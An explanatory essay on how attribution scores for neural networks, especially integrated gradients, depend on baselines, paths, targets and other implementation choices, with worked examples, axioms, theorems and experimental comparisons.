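# How much attribution scores depend on baselines and implementation choices

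## Attribution scores and the choices behind them

Attribution methods are used to explain a chosen output of a neural network. They give each part of the input, or each component inside the network, an attribution score, which is a number for its share in that output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which high-scoring pixels stand out. For a language model, the parts may be the words of the prompt or components inside the model.

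People use attribution scores to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) scored the words in questions that a network had classified by the type of answer they need. "How many" was a sensible cue for numerical questions and scored high, but the name "charles" also scored high for a yes/no question, an undesirable correlation that the network had learned.

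Nobody can measure the correct attribution scores directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an input with d features has d unknown scores but only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many divisions add up to the correct total. An analyst has to choose among them by convention, and two analysts with different conventions can get different scores from the same network and input.

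### From gradients to integrated gradients

The simplest scores come from gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to one feature measures local sensitivity, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

A feature's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that feature, which is different from how much the feature contributed to the output. In the linear model F = 3a + 2b with a = 4 and b = 1, the output is 14 and the gradients are the coefficients, 3 and 2. Most people dividing up the 14 would credit a with 12 and b with 2, which is each coefficient times its feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient as a deep network's counterpart to a coefficient, so gradient × input (each feature's gradient times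 its value) is a reasonable first attempt at a score.

The attempt fails where a function flattens out. Their example has a single variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the output is 1, compared with 0 at x = 0, so x accounts for the entire rise. But the function is flat around x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods assign x a score of 0, even though it is the only variable. This is called saturation, and it doesn't require a sharp corner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smooth example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the output is about 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the gradient is only about 0.034.

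Integrated gradients (IG), the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. The baseline is a reference input that stands for "absent", such as a black image. For input x, baseline x′ and feature i, the score is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is how much feature i changes from the baseline to the input.

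With baseline 0, the line in the saturation example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance gives a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, IG scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

With a baseline of 1, however, the same calculation returns 0, because the output is the same at 1 as at 2. Both results are correct because they compare x = 2 with different baselines, x = 0 in the first case and x = 1 in the second.

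### Components, interventions and overlap

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Each layer reads these lists and adds its results to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between token positions, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, also known as feed-forward blocks, process each position separately. Each MLP block contains a wide layer of hidden values called neurons. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

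Scoring neurons instead of blocks means scoring far more components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the models they studied, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. The meaning of "neuron" can also differ between papers. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, use it to mean a neuron row, which is one row of a weight matrix and produces one output dimension. They include rows from attention layers as well as MLP blocks.

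Ablation tests a component by replacing its activation (its value during a run) with something uninformative, usually zero or the component's average over a dataset, and measuring how the output changes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that it typically falls outside the range of states that occurred during training. Some of the change in the output may therefore come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the component.

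Activation patching is more selective, since the replacement comes from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation pasted in. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the patched component carries information about the landmark. Pasting from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead pick out where the model stores the language of the prompt.

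The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting from an altered prompt into the original shows which components the behaviour needs, while pasting the other way shows which ones are enough to restore it. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, removing one at a time won't identify either of them.

Patching 300,000 neurons one by one takes 300,000 runs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between each neuron's two activations by a gradient. This is gradient × input applied to activations inside the model. Researchers often use such estimates to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections responsible for a particular behaviour.

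Most studies compare two sets of scores using either Spearman rank correlation or the Jaccard index. Spearman rank correlation compares whole orderings. It is 1 when the orderings are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The Jaccard index compares two selected sets by dividing the size of their overlap by the size of their union. Two lists of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33, even though they share half their neurons. Longer lists also overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 10% of a model's components score about 0.05, and two of 30% score about 0.18.

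Two rankings can have a high Spearman correlation, which covers every component, and still differ on the selected components, which are usually the only ones a claim concerns. When Eswar and colleagues computed IG scores from 8 text samples and again from 128, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.965, but the two selections of 30% of rows had a Jaccard index of 0.756.

### The analyst's choices

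Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five "specification choices". The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The reference is what the input is compared with, and the path is the route between the two. For methods that alter inputs, the perturbation distribution determines which altered versions count as neighbours of the original. The conservation rule determines what quantity passes backward through the network. They argue that every method makes such choices, so a score is meaningful only together with them. Their survey covers input features. A working list for components of a language model differs slightly: target output, baseline, path, number of steps, backward rule, unit scored, and pooling over tokens and examples.

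The first choice is the target output, because every attribution score is a share of it. The target may be a probability, a logit or a difference between logits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement using the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one ("are" minus "is"). With this target, a component that raises both logits equally gets no credit. Eswar and colleagues make a similar subtraction for refusal, contrasting matched harmful and harmless prompts. They argue that scores from a single prompt would mostly identify rows that process prompts in general.

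*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) lists baselines that researchers have tried, including all-zero inputs, several kinds of noise, blurred images, dataset averages and the most distant valid input. It also cites several studies in which different baselines gave different attributions. Researchers disagree even on what makes a baseline "neutral". Sundararajan and colleagues advise a baseline whose output is near zero, while Morasso and colleagues want one on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class. For a two-class model that outputs the probability of one class, the baseline's output would be near 0 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. If the model's output for the actual input is 0.9, the total attribution shared among the features is about 0.9 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second.

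The path affects the scores when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use F = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From baseline (0, 0), the straight line gives each feature 1/2; from baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, since only x₂ changes. If the baseline stays at (0, 0) but the path raises x₁ first and then x₂, the scores are again 0 and 1, because raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero.

The number of steps matters because programs approximate the integral with an average over a finite number of points. In the saturation example, with evenly spaced points ending at the input, 25 points give a score of 0.96 and five give 0.8. A single point falls on the input itself, so the method reduces to gradient × input and gives a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation system took 100 to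 1,000. For internal units, Arora and colleagues used 10 steps and Eswar and colleagues used 16. Those numbers may be enough, but the figures from Sundararajan and colleagues are for input features and don't show whether they are.

Gradients reach the early layers by passing backward through the later ones, and an analyst can change the rule for passing them back. In a ReLU unit, which computes max(0, z), the true gradient lets a backward signal through only if z was positive. Wang and colleagues contrast this with two older rules from image research. Deconvolution ignores z and blocks negative signals, while guided backpropagation blocks a signal if either z or the signal itself is negative. If z = −1 and the signal is 3, the true gradient passes 0 and deconvolution passes 3. If z = 1 and the signal is −3, the true gradient passes −3 but both alternatives pass 0, which removes evidence against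 the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules that pass a fixed total of credit backward from layer to layer. Relevance patching (RelP) uses such rules in place of the true gradient in attribution patching.

The unit being scored can be a head, a whole block, a neuron or a neuron row, and the result also depends on where inside a block it is measured. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units for a circuit when they scored the hidden values of MLP blocks than when they scored the blocks' outputs.

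Pooling combines many scores for one unit into a single score, and the method used can change how units rank. A neuron that scores +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half gets zero from a plain sum but ranks near the top when absolute values are summed. Three studies from 2026, all of which score MLP neurons, show how much practice varies. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, one of the three, uses attribution patching to find the neurons that support particular tasks.

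| Choice | Arora and colleagues | Li and Subramani | *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the neuron's activation on a counterfactual sentence, or zero | its activation on a minimally altered prompt with a different answer | its activation on an alternative input |
| Path and steps | straight line with 10 steps for IG; a single backward pass for RelP | straight line with several steps for the IG variant; a single backward pass for RelP | none; one gradient |
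| Backward rule | true gradient, or RelP | true gradient, or RelP | true gradient |
| Tokens | each position counts as a separate unit | not a separate choice in the definition of a circuit | final prompt token only |
| Examples | average over 300 sentence pairs | top 10% of neurons for each prompt, then those that recur in at least half of 1,000 prompts | sum over all examples of a task |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. That seems right for scores that measure different things. But different choices are less of an excuse when both methods are used to estimate the same measurable quantity, such as the effect of ablating a neuron, because if the estimates differ,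 at least one of them is wrong.

### From a ranking to a claim about safety

A claim that certain neurons make a model refuse harmful requests often starts with a ranking by attribution score. An analyst scores every neuron, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then usually runs intervention experiments on those. The analyst may therefore never test a neuron that would have ranked high with a different baseline.

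Attribution rankings can also influence how a model is trained. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, studied defences that lower one risk of a language model, such as harmful content, but raise another, such as leaks of private data. They used attribution to pick candidate neurons for each risk, then changed those neurons' activations to see which ones pushed the two risks in opposite directions. They froze the parameters tied to those neurons while training the defence. In five selected cases, freezing offset between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase. The interventions provide evidence for the final set of neurons beyond the ranking itself, but they tested only neurons that had been picked by attribution.

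Such work assumes that the scoring method separates important components from unimportant ones. Eswar and colleagues call this the "selector-faithfulness assumption". They find it in pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller), the search for circuits and safety editing, and say that researchers rarely test it directly.

Changing one of these choices can affect the scores, the ranking and the conclusion, and each needs to be checked separately. Doubling every score, for example, changes all the numbers but not the ranking. Changing the method often changes the ranking too. Li and Subramani found a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.36 between the scores that two methods gave to the same components on the same example.

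A conclusion can hold even when the ranking changes, depending on how the analyst words it. In the experiments by Eswar and colleagues, LRP and IG selected largely different rows, yet zeroing either selection made models refuse requests involving hate or crime. The claim that zeroing the selected rows is enough to produce refusal therefore holds under either method, but the claim that refusal resides only in those rows does not.

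A stable ranking can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The same study ranked the rows of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by average activation, and the rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples correlated at 0.994. But zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows, which should have mattered least, severely damaged the model's ability to predict text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 139,874, compared with 97.8 when the rows were selected using IG.

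Interventions of this kind are the best available check on a ranking, but they also involve choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the output measure or the method of corrupting the prompt could lead to a different interpretation of the same model.

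## What mathematics fixes and what it leaves to choice

Experiments alone can't easily settle which attribution formula is right. One test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the network's output falls. A large fall may mean that the scores were good, but it may also mean that the training data contained nothing like the altered image. When Sundararajan and colleagues developed IG, every test they could think of had a similar problem, because a bad result could come from the altered data, the network or the attribution method. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have, and looked for methods that satisfy them.

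### The axioms

Each axiom concerns a network's output, an input and a baseline.

- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. If the output doesn't depend on a feature at all, that feature must get zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, whatever their internal layout.
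- Completeness: the scores must add up to the change in output from baseline to input, as IG scores do.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores.

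The plain gradient violates the first part of sensitivity, as the saturation example showed. LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, violate implementation invariance because they use differences over finite steps, for which the chain rule does not hold. IG satisfies all five axioms. It satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradients of the output with respect to the input, which depend on the function the network computes and not on how it is implemented.

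Implementation invariance has a practical motive. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can end at different parameter values that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for an explanation to depend on which of these values training reached.

### One product, many splits

IG belongs to a larger family called path methods. A path method travels from the baseline to the input along some route γ and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

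score of feature i = ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂x_i at γ(t)] × γ_i′(t) dt

IG is the path method that follows a straight line. Every path method satisfies completeness, because the attributions accumulated along the path add up to the total change in output.

A product of two features is enough to show how much freedom remains. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and take the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. On a straight line from the baseline (a, b), these average (b + 3)/2 and (a + 2)/2, so the IG scores are

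score of x₁ = (2 − a)(b + 3)/2

score of x₂ = (3 − b)(a + 2)/2

| Baseline | Route to (2, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | straight line | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | straight line | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | straight line | 6 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | straight line | −3 | 9 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 | 0 |

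Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, and it is 0 at every baseline in the table. The scores add up to 6 in every row, but x₁ gets all 6 in one row and none in another. With the baseline (4, 0), its score is negative because x₁ has fallen from 4 to 2. Moving the baseline from (2, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (0, 3) produces every split from 0/6 to 6/0.

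Requiring the baseline to produce a neutral output does not determine a unique baseline. This requirement gives one equation, but a baseline with d features has d unknowns, so in general a surface of inputs satisfies it.

A stricter definition of "neutral" doesn't remove this freedom. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) explicitly defines the neutral output as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Its algorithm changes the input step by step to bring the model's prediction closer to this target, then uses the final input as the baseline. That baseline still depends on the chosen settings for damping, smoothing and step size, and the model's prediction for it can fall short of the target.

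The last two rows keep the baseline at (0, 0) and change only the route, and whichever feature moves last gets the full score of 6. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows this geometrically. When the function is x₁x₂, the score of x₁ is the area under the route and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Here the two areas make up a 2 by 3 rectangle, so completeness fixes their total at 6, but the route determines how that total is divided between the features.

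### What singles out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. They first stated that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found gaps in both steps.

The first step relied on a theorem from economics about dividing a supplier's total cost among its customers. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that neural networks don't fit this description. Their outputs can fall when a feature rises, so attribution methods have to allow negative scores, and the theorem no longer applies.

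Their counterexample uses routes that double back. In the product example, one such route starts at (0, 0), goes once around the edge of the rectangle through (2, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 3), returns to (0, 0), and then goes straight to (2, 3). The loop gives x₁ a score of −6 and x₂ a score of 6, and the straight line adds 3 to each, so x₁ ends with −3 and x₂ with 9. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x₁ a negative score even though raising x₁ never lowers the output in the rectangle.

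To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. They proved that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity are the averages of monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction. Even the repaired theorem therefore leaves a large family of methods. From the baseline (0, 0), it still permits every split of the 6 from 0/6 to 6/0.

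The extra axiom is easier to defend for input features than for neurons. The conductance method runs IG on the input and tracks how much of the credit passes through each hidden neuron. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, a neuron's activation may rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful.

The second step fails for a simpler reason. The symmetry axiom constrains two features only when they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. At (2, 3) the values differ, so the axiom doesn't apply, even though the function is symmetric. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight whenever the values match and can bend when they don't. From (0, 0) to (2, 3) it passes through the points (t² + t, t² + 2t) and gives scores of about 3.17 and 2.83. This refutes the claim of uniqueness, though they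 call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines for it.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) closed this gap with an axiom called affine scale invariance. It requires the scores to stay the same when an analyst changes a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and converts the input, baseline and model to match. They proved that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

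The product example shows how the two axioms work together. If we measure x₁ in units of 2 and x₂ in units of 3, the input becomes (1, 1), the baseline stays at (0, 0), and the function becomes 6 times the product of the new features. The features now have equal values, so symmetry applies and each must get a score of 3. Converting back to the original units doesn't change the scores.

The theorem compares only single-path methods, but averages over several paths can also satisfy these axioms. The best-known average is the Shapley value, which changes the features one at a time and averages over every order. It also gives 3/3 for the product. The two methods differ on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG gives x₁ the whole change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the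 output rises only once both have moved. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave further sets of axioms that only IG satisfies among baseline methods. These are useful mainly for showing what a preference for IG involves. One set specifies how to divide credit for a product of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the total because x₁ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Another set includes proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's amount when the output depends only on the sum of the features. Proportionality is sensible for investors who pool their dollars, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it is less natural for machine learning. They think it unlikely that a single best attribution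 method exists.

All of these theorems characterise a rule that computes scores from a network, an input and a baseline. They take the baseline as given and provide no reason to choose one over another.

### Shifting the data and shifting the logits

Two further arguments show that a convention for choosing the baseline or the target can change the scores when the predictions stay the same.

The first comes from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017). They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Without retraining, they then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0. A first-layer neuron computes w·x + b, so if every input shifts by m, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights,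 and the same gradients and prediction for every digit.

Their IG scores differ if both use an all-zero baseline, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The same thing happens in the product example if we record x₁ as u₁ = x₁ + 1 and leave u₂ = x₂. The function becomes (u₁ − 1)u₂, and the input becomes (3, 3). The output is still 6 at the input and 0 at the all-zero baseline. But IG now gives 4.5 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 3, because u₁ = 0 corresponds to x₁ = −1.

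This happens because the instruction "use zero" refers to a different image when the encoding changes. It doesn't violate implementation invariance, since the two networks give different outputs for the same array of numbers. It doesn't violate affine scale invariance either, because that axiom applies when the baseline is transformed along with the data.

Defining the baseline by its meaning solves part of the problem. When Kindermans and colleagues set every baseline pixel to the lowest value in the dataset, the baseline moved with the shift and both networks got the same scores. They then added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The lowest-value baseline is uniform, so it did not include the pattern, and the checks appeared in the saliency map. Adding the pattern to the baseline too would require knowing how the data were prepared. Kindermans and colleagues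 note that such errors are harder to notice in audio and language, where people can't easily inspect the result by eye.

The second argument concerns the target. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels between the numerator and denominator. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* to show that logit gradients can be almost anything.

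A two-class model with logits x₁x₂ and 0 gives the first class a probability of about 99.8% at (2, 3). With the baseline (0, 0), the IG scores for the first logit are 3 and 3. Adding 10x₁ to both logits leaves every probability unchanged but changes the scores to 23 and 3. Subtracting x₁x₂ from both original logits also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the first logit is then 0 everywhere, so both scores are 0.

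*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a real image classifier, VGG19. After the network was deliberately altered, saliency maps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while maps computed from its probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two ordinary training runs could, in principle, produce networks that differ in this way.

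Logit gradients in ordinary networks still usually look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what the images in each class look like. When they trained networks to make this implicit model more accurate, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and making it less accurate had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear saliency map may partly show what is typical of a class rather than what made the network prefer that class to the others.

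A difference between two logits avoids the problem because g cancels in the subtraction. This is another advantage of targets such as "are" minus "is". A single logit still has the problem, even with a method that satisfies implementation invariance, because the axiom applies only to networks that agree on the chosen output, and these networks agree only on the probabilities.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

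People often want to use attribution scores to predict how the output would change if a feature changed a little. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of models, complete and linear methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

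"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the linearity axiom. It concerns additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. In such a model, a linear method must give each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. If the method is also complete, that score must equal the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average over the baseline if the baseline is a distribution. IG satisfies both conditions, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

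A positive score from a complete method doesn't show that raising a feature will raise the output. For example, let model A, with one feature, be f(x) = x, and let model B rise as 3x until x = 1/2 and then fall as 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase from x = 1 raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B.

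The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. A single baseline point, such as a black image, must itself lie outside. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it contains models that behave that way there and continue elsewhere in two linear pieces. Moderately sized ReLU networks can meet this condition. Linear models don't, and the usual methods recover their behaviour exactly.

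Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. They then considered a user who must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom) is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit each hypothesis. The theorem is

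specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and it limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to that description. It proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information.

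The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that real networks behave better. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could show which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and IG performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

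They respond to their own result by saying that the user should first state the task exactly. If the task is to find out whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output, they proved that the gradient is enough to determine this without error. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five random trials, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

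### When there is a reason to choose a baseline

Sarpong and Commey respond differently to the disagreement between baselines. In their version of the product example, they say the two baselines "answer different comparison questions", so both sets of scores are valid. On this view, the baseline is part of the question, so it is not a defect that the scores change with it.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because the user still needs a reason to ask one of the questions. Suppose x₁ is the price of an item in a shop and x₂ is the number of customers who buy one, so their product is the day's revenue. A shopkeeper who has always charged 2 and wants to know how much today's three customers brought in should compare today with (2, 0), which gives the customers all the credit. A shopkeeper who used to give the item away to the same three people should compare today with (0, 3), which gives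 the price all the credit. Both have good reasons for their baseline. Neither set of scores can tell someone whether price or customers matter more if that person has no comparison in mind.

Some questions don't involve a distant baseline. If the shopkeeper is considering a small price rise and expects the same customers to buy, the relevant number is the gradient, which is 3 at today's values whichever baseline in the table is used. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against using complete and linear methods for this kind of question.

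A planned intervention also gives a reason to choose a particular baseline. If researchers want scores that predict what happens when they set a neuron to zero, the right baseline for that neuron is zero. If they plan to replace its activation with the one from a harmless prompt, the right baseline is that activation. They can then test the predictions by carrying out the intervention. A contrast between outputs can also justify a baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek note that, for a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another, their target prediction could favour the alternative class or rate the two equally.

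Convention is a weaker reason for choosing a baseline. A black image is a common baseline for image classifiers, but IG must then give every black pixel in the input a score of zero, because its value matches the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem for a picture of a blackbird. The scores correctly measure the effect of departures from black, but they don't show a user whether the network relied on the bird's plumage.

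Even a well-chosen baseline fixes only the two ends of the comparison, not the route between them. If both the price and the number of customers started at zero, the revenue of 6 depends on both, and how it is split between them depends on the route. The user may have a reason to prefer one route, for example because the shopkeeper set the price before anyone came in. Without such a reason, the user can report the outputs: 0 with only the price, 0 with only the customers and 6 with both. Dividing the 6 into 3 and 3 adds a convention to those facts and hides that neither feature produces any revenue alone.

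## Experiments that change the baseline or the path

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied IG with different baselines to the image classifier Inception V4. The classifier was trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. Each baseline they tried implies a different definition of a missing pixel, and each has a side effect.

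| Baseline | What a "missing" pixel becomes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or any single colour | that colour | pixels that already have the colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | the valid value farthest from its own | the baseline still contains a lot of information about the image |
| Blurred copy | a weighted average of itself and its neighbours | pixels that resemble their neighbours score little |
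| Uniform noise | a random valid value | pixels that happen to match their random value score almost nothing |
| Gaussian noise | its own value plus random noise | chance matches again, and the result depends on the noise level |
| Average over many baselines | a range of values, for example from training images | the scores take more computation to settle |

Most of these side effects come from the factor (x_i − x′_i) in the IG formula, which is 0 wherever the image matches the baseline. As with the blackbird, the black parts of a killer whale in one of their photographs received no credit for the prediction "killer whale". The problem is more serious in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma and the lesion itself would score close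 to zero. In a non-image example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of 0 it would get no credit for a prediction of high risk.

The maximum-distance baseline avoids zero differences between the image and the baseline by moving every pixel at least half the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.2 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.7 becomes 0. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, which is a strange way to represent missing information. Morasso and colleagues add that when a baseline is far from the data, the distance dominates the scores, and inputs from different classes get very similar attributions.

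Choosing the baseline whose saliency map looks best can mislead, as Sturmfels and colleagues showed. They altered the MNIST digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer, and trained a network that relied heavily on that corner. IG scores averaged over training images highlighted the corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a neat outline of the digit that anyone judging by eye would have preferred.

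### Three methods under three baselines

Numerical tests usually change pixels in order of their scores. A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an image that is all filler, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly confidence rises. The result of each test is the area under its confidence curve. DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

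*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DiffID to compare three methods on 500 ImageNet images and the ResNet18 classifier. Guided IG and Spectral IG use curved paths from the baseline to the image.

| Method | Zero (black) baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
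| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

IG scores lower than Guided IG with the zero and mean baselines but higher with the blurred one, so a researcher who tried only one baseline could have concluded that either method was better. Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one raised IG's score by 0.147, while keeping the black baseline and switching to Guided IG would have raised the score by only 0.098.

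Spectral IG is Kim and colleagues' own method, and its scores vary least across the three baselines. However, their main comparisons start both Spectral IG and IG from a black image, where Spectral IG's advantage is greatest. It scores more than twice as high as IG with that baseline, but only 0.314 against IG's 0.304 with a blurred one, and Guided IG scores slightly higher than Spectral IG with the mean baseline. Much of Spectral IG's lead over IG therefore comes from using a baseline that works poorly for IG. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

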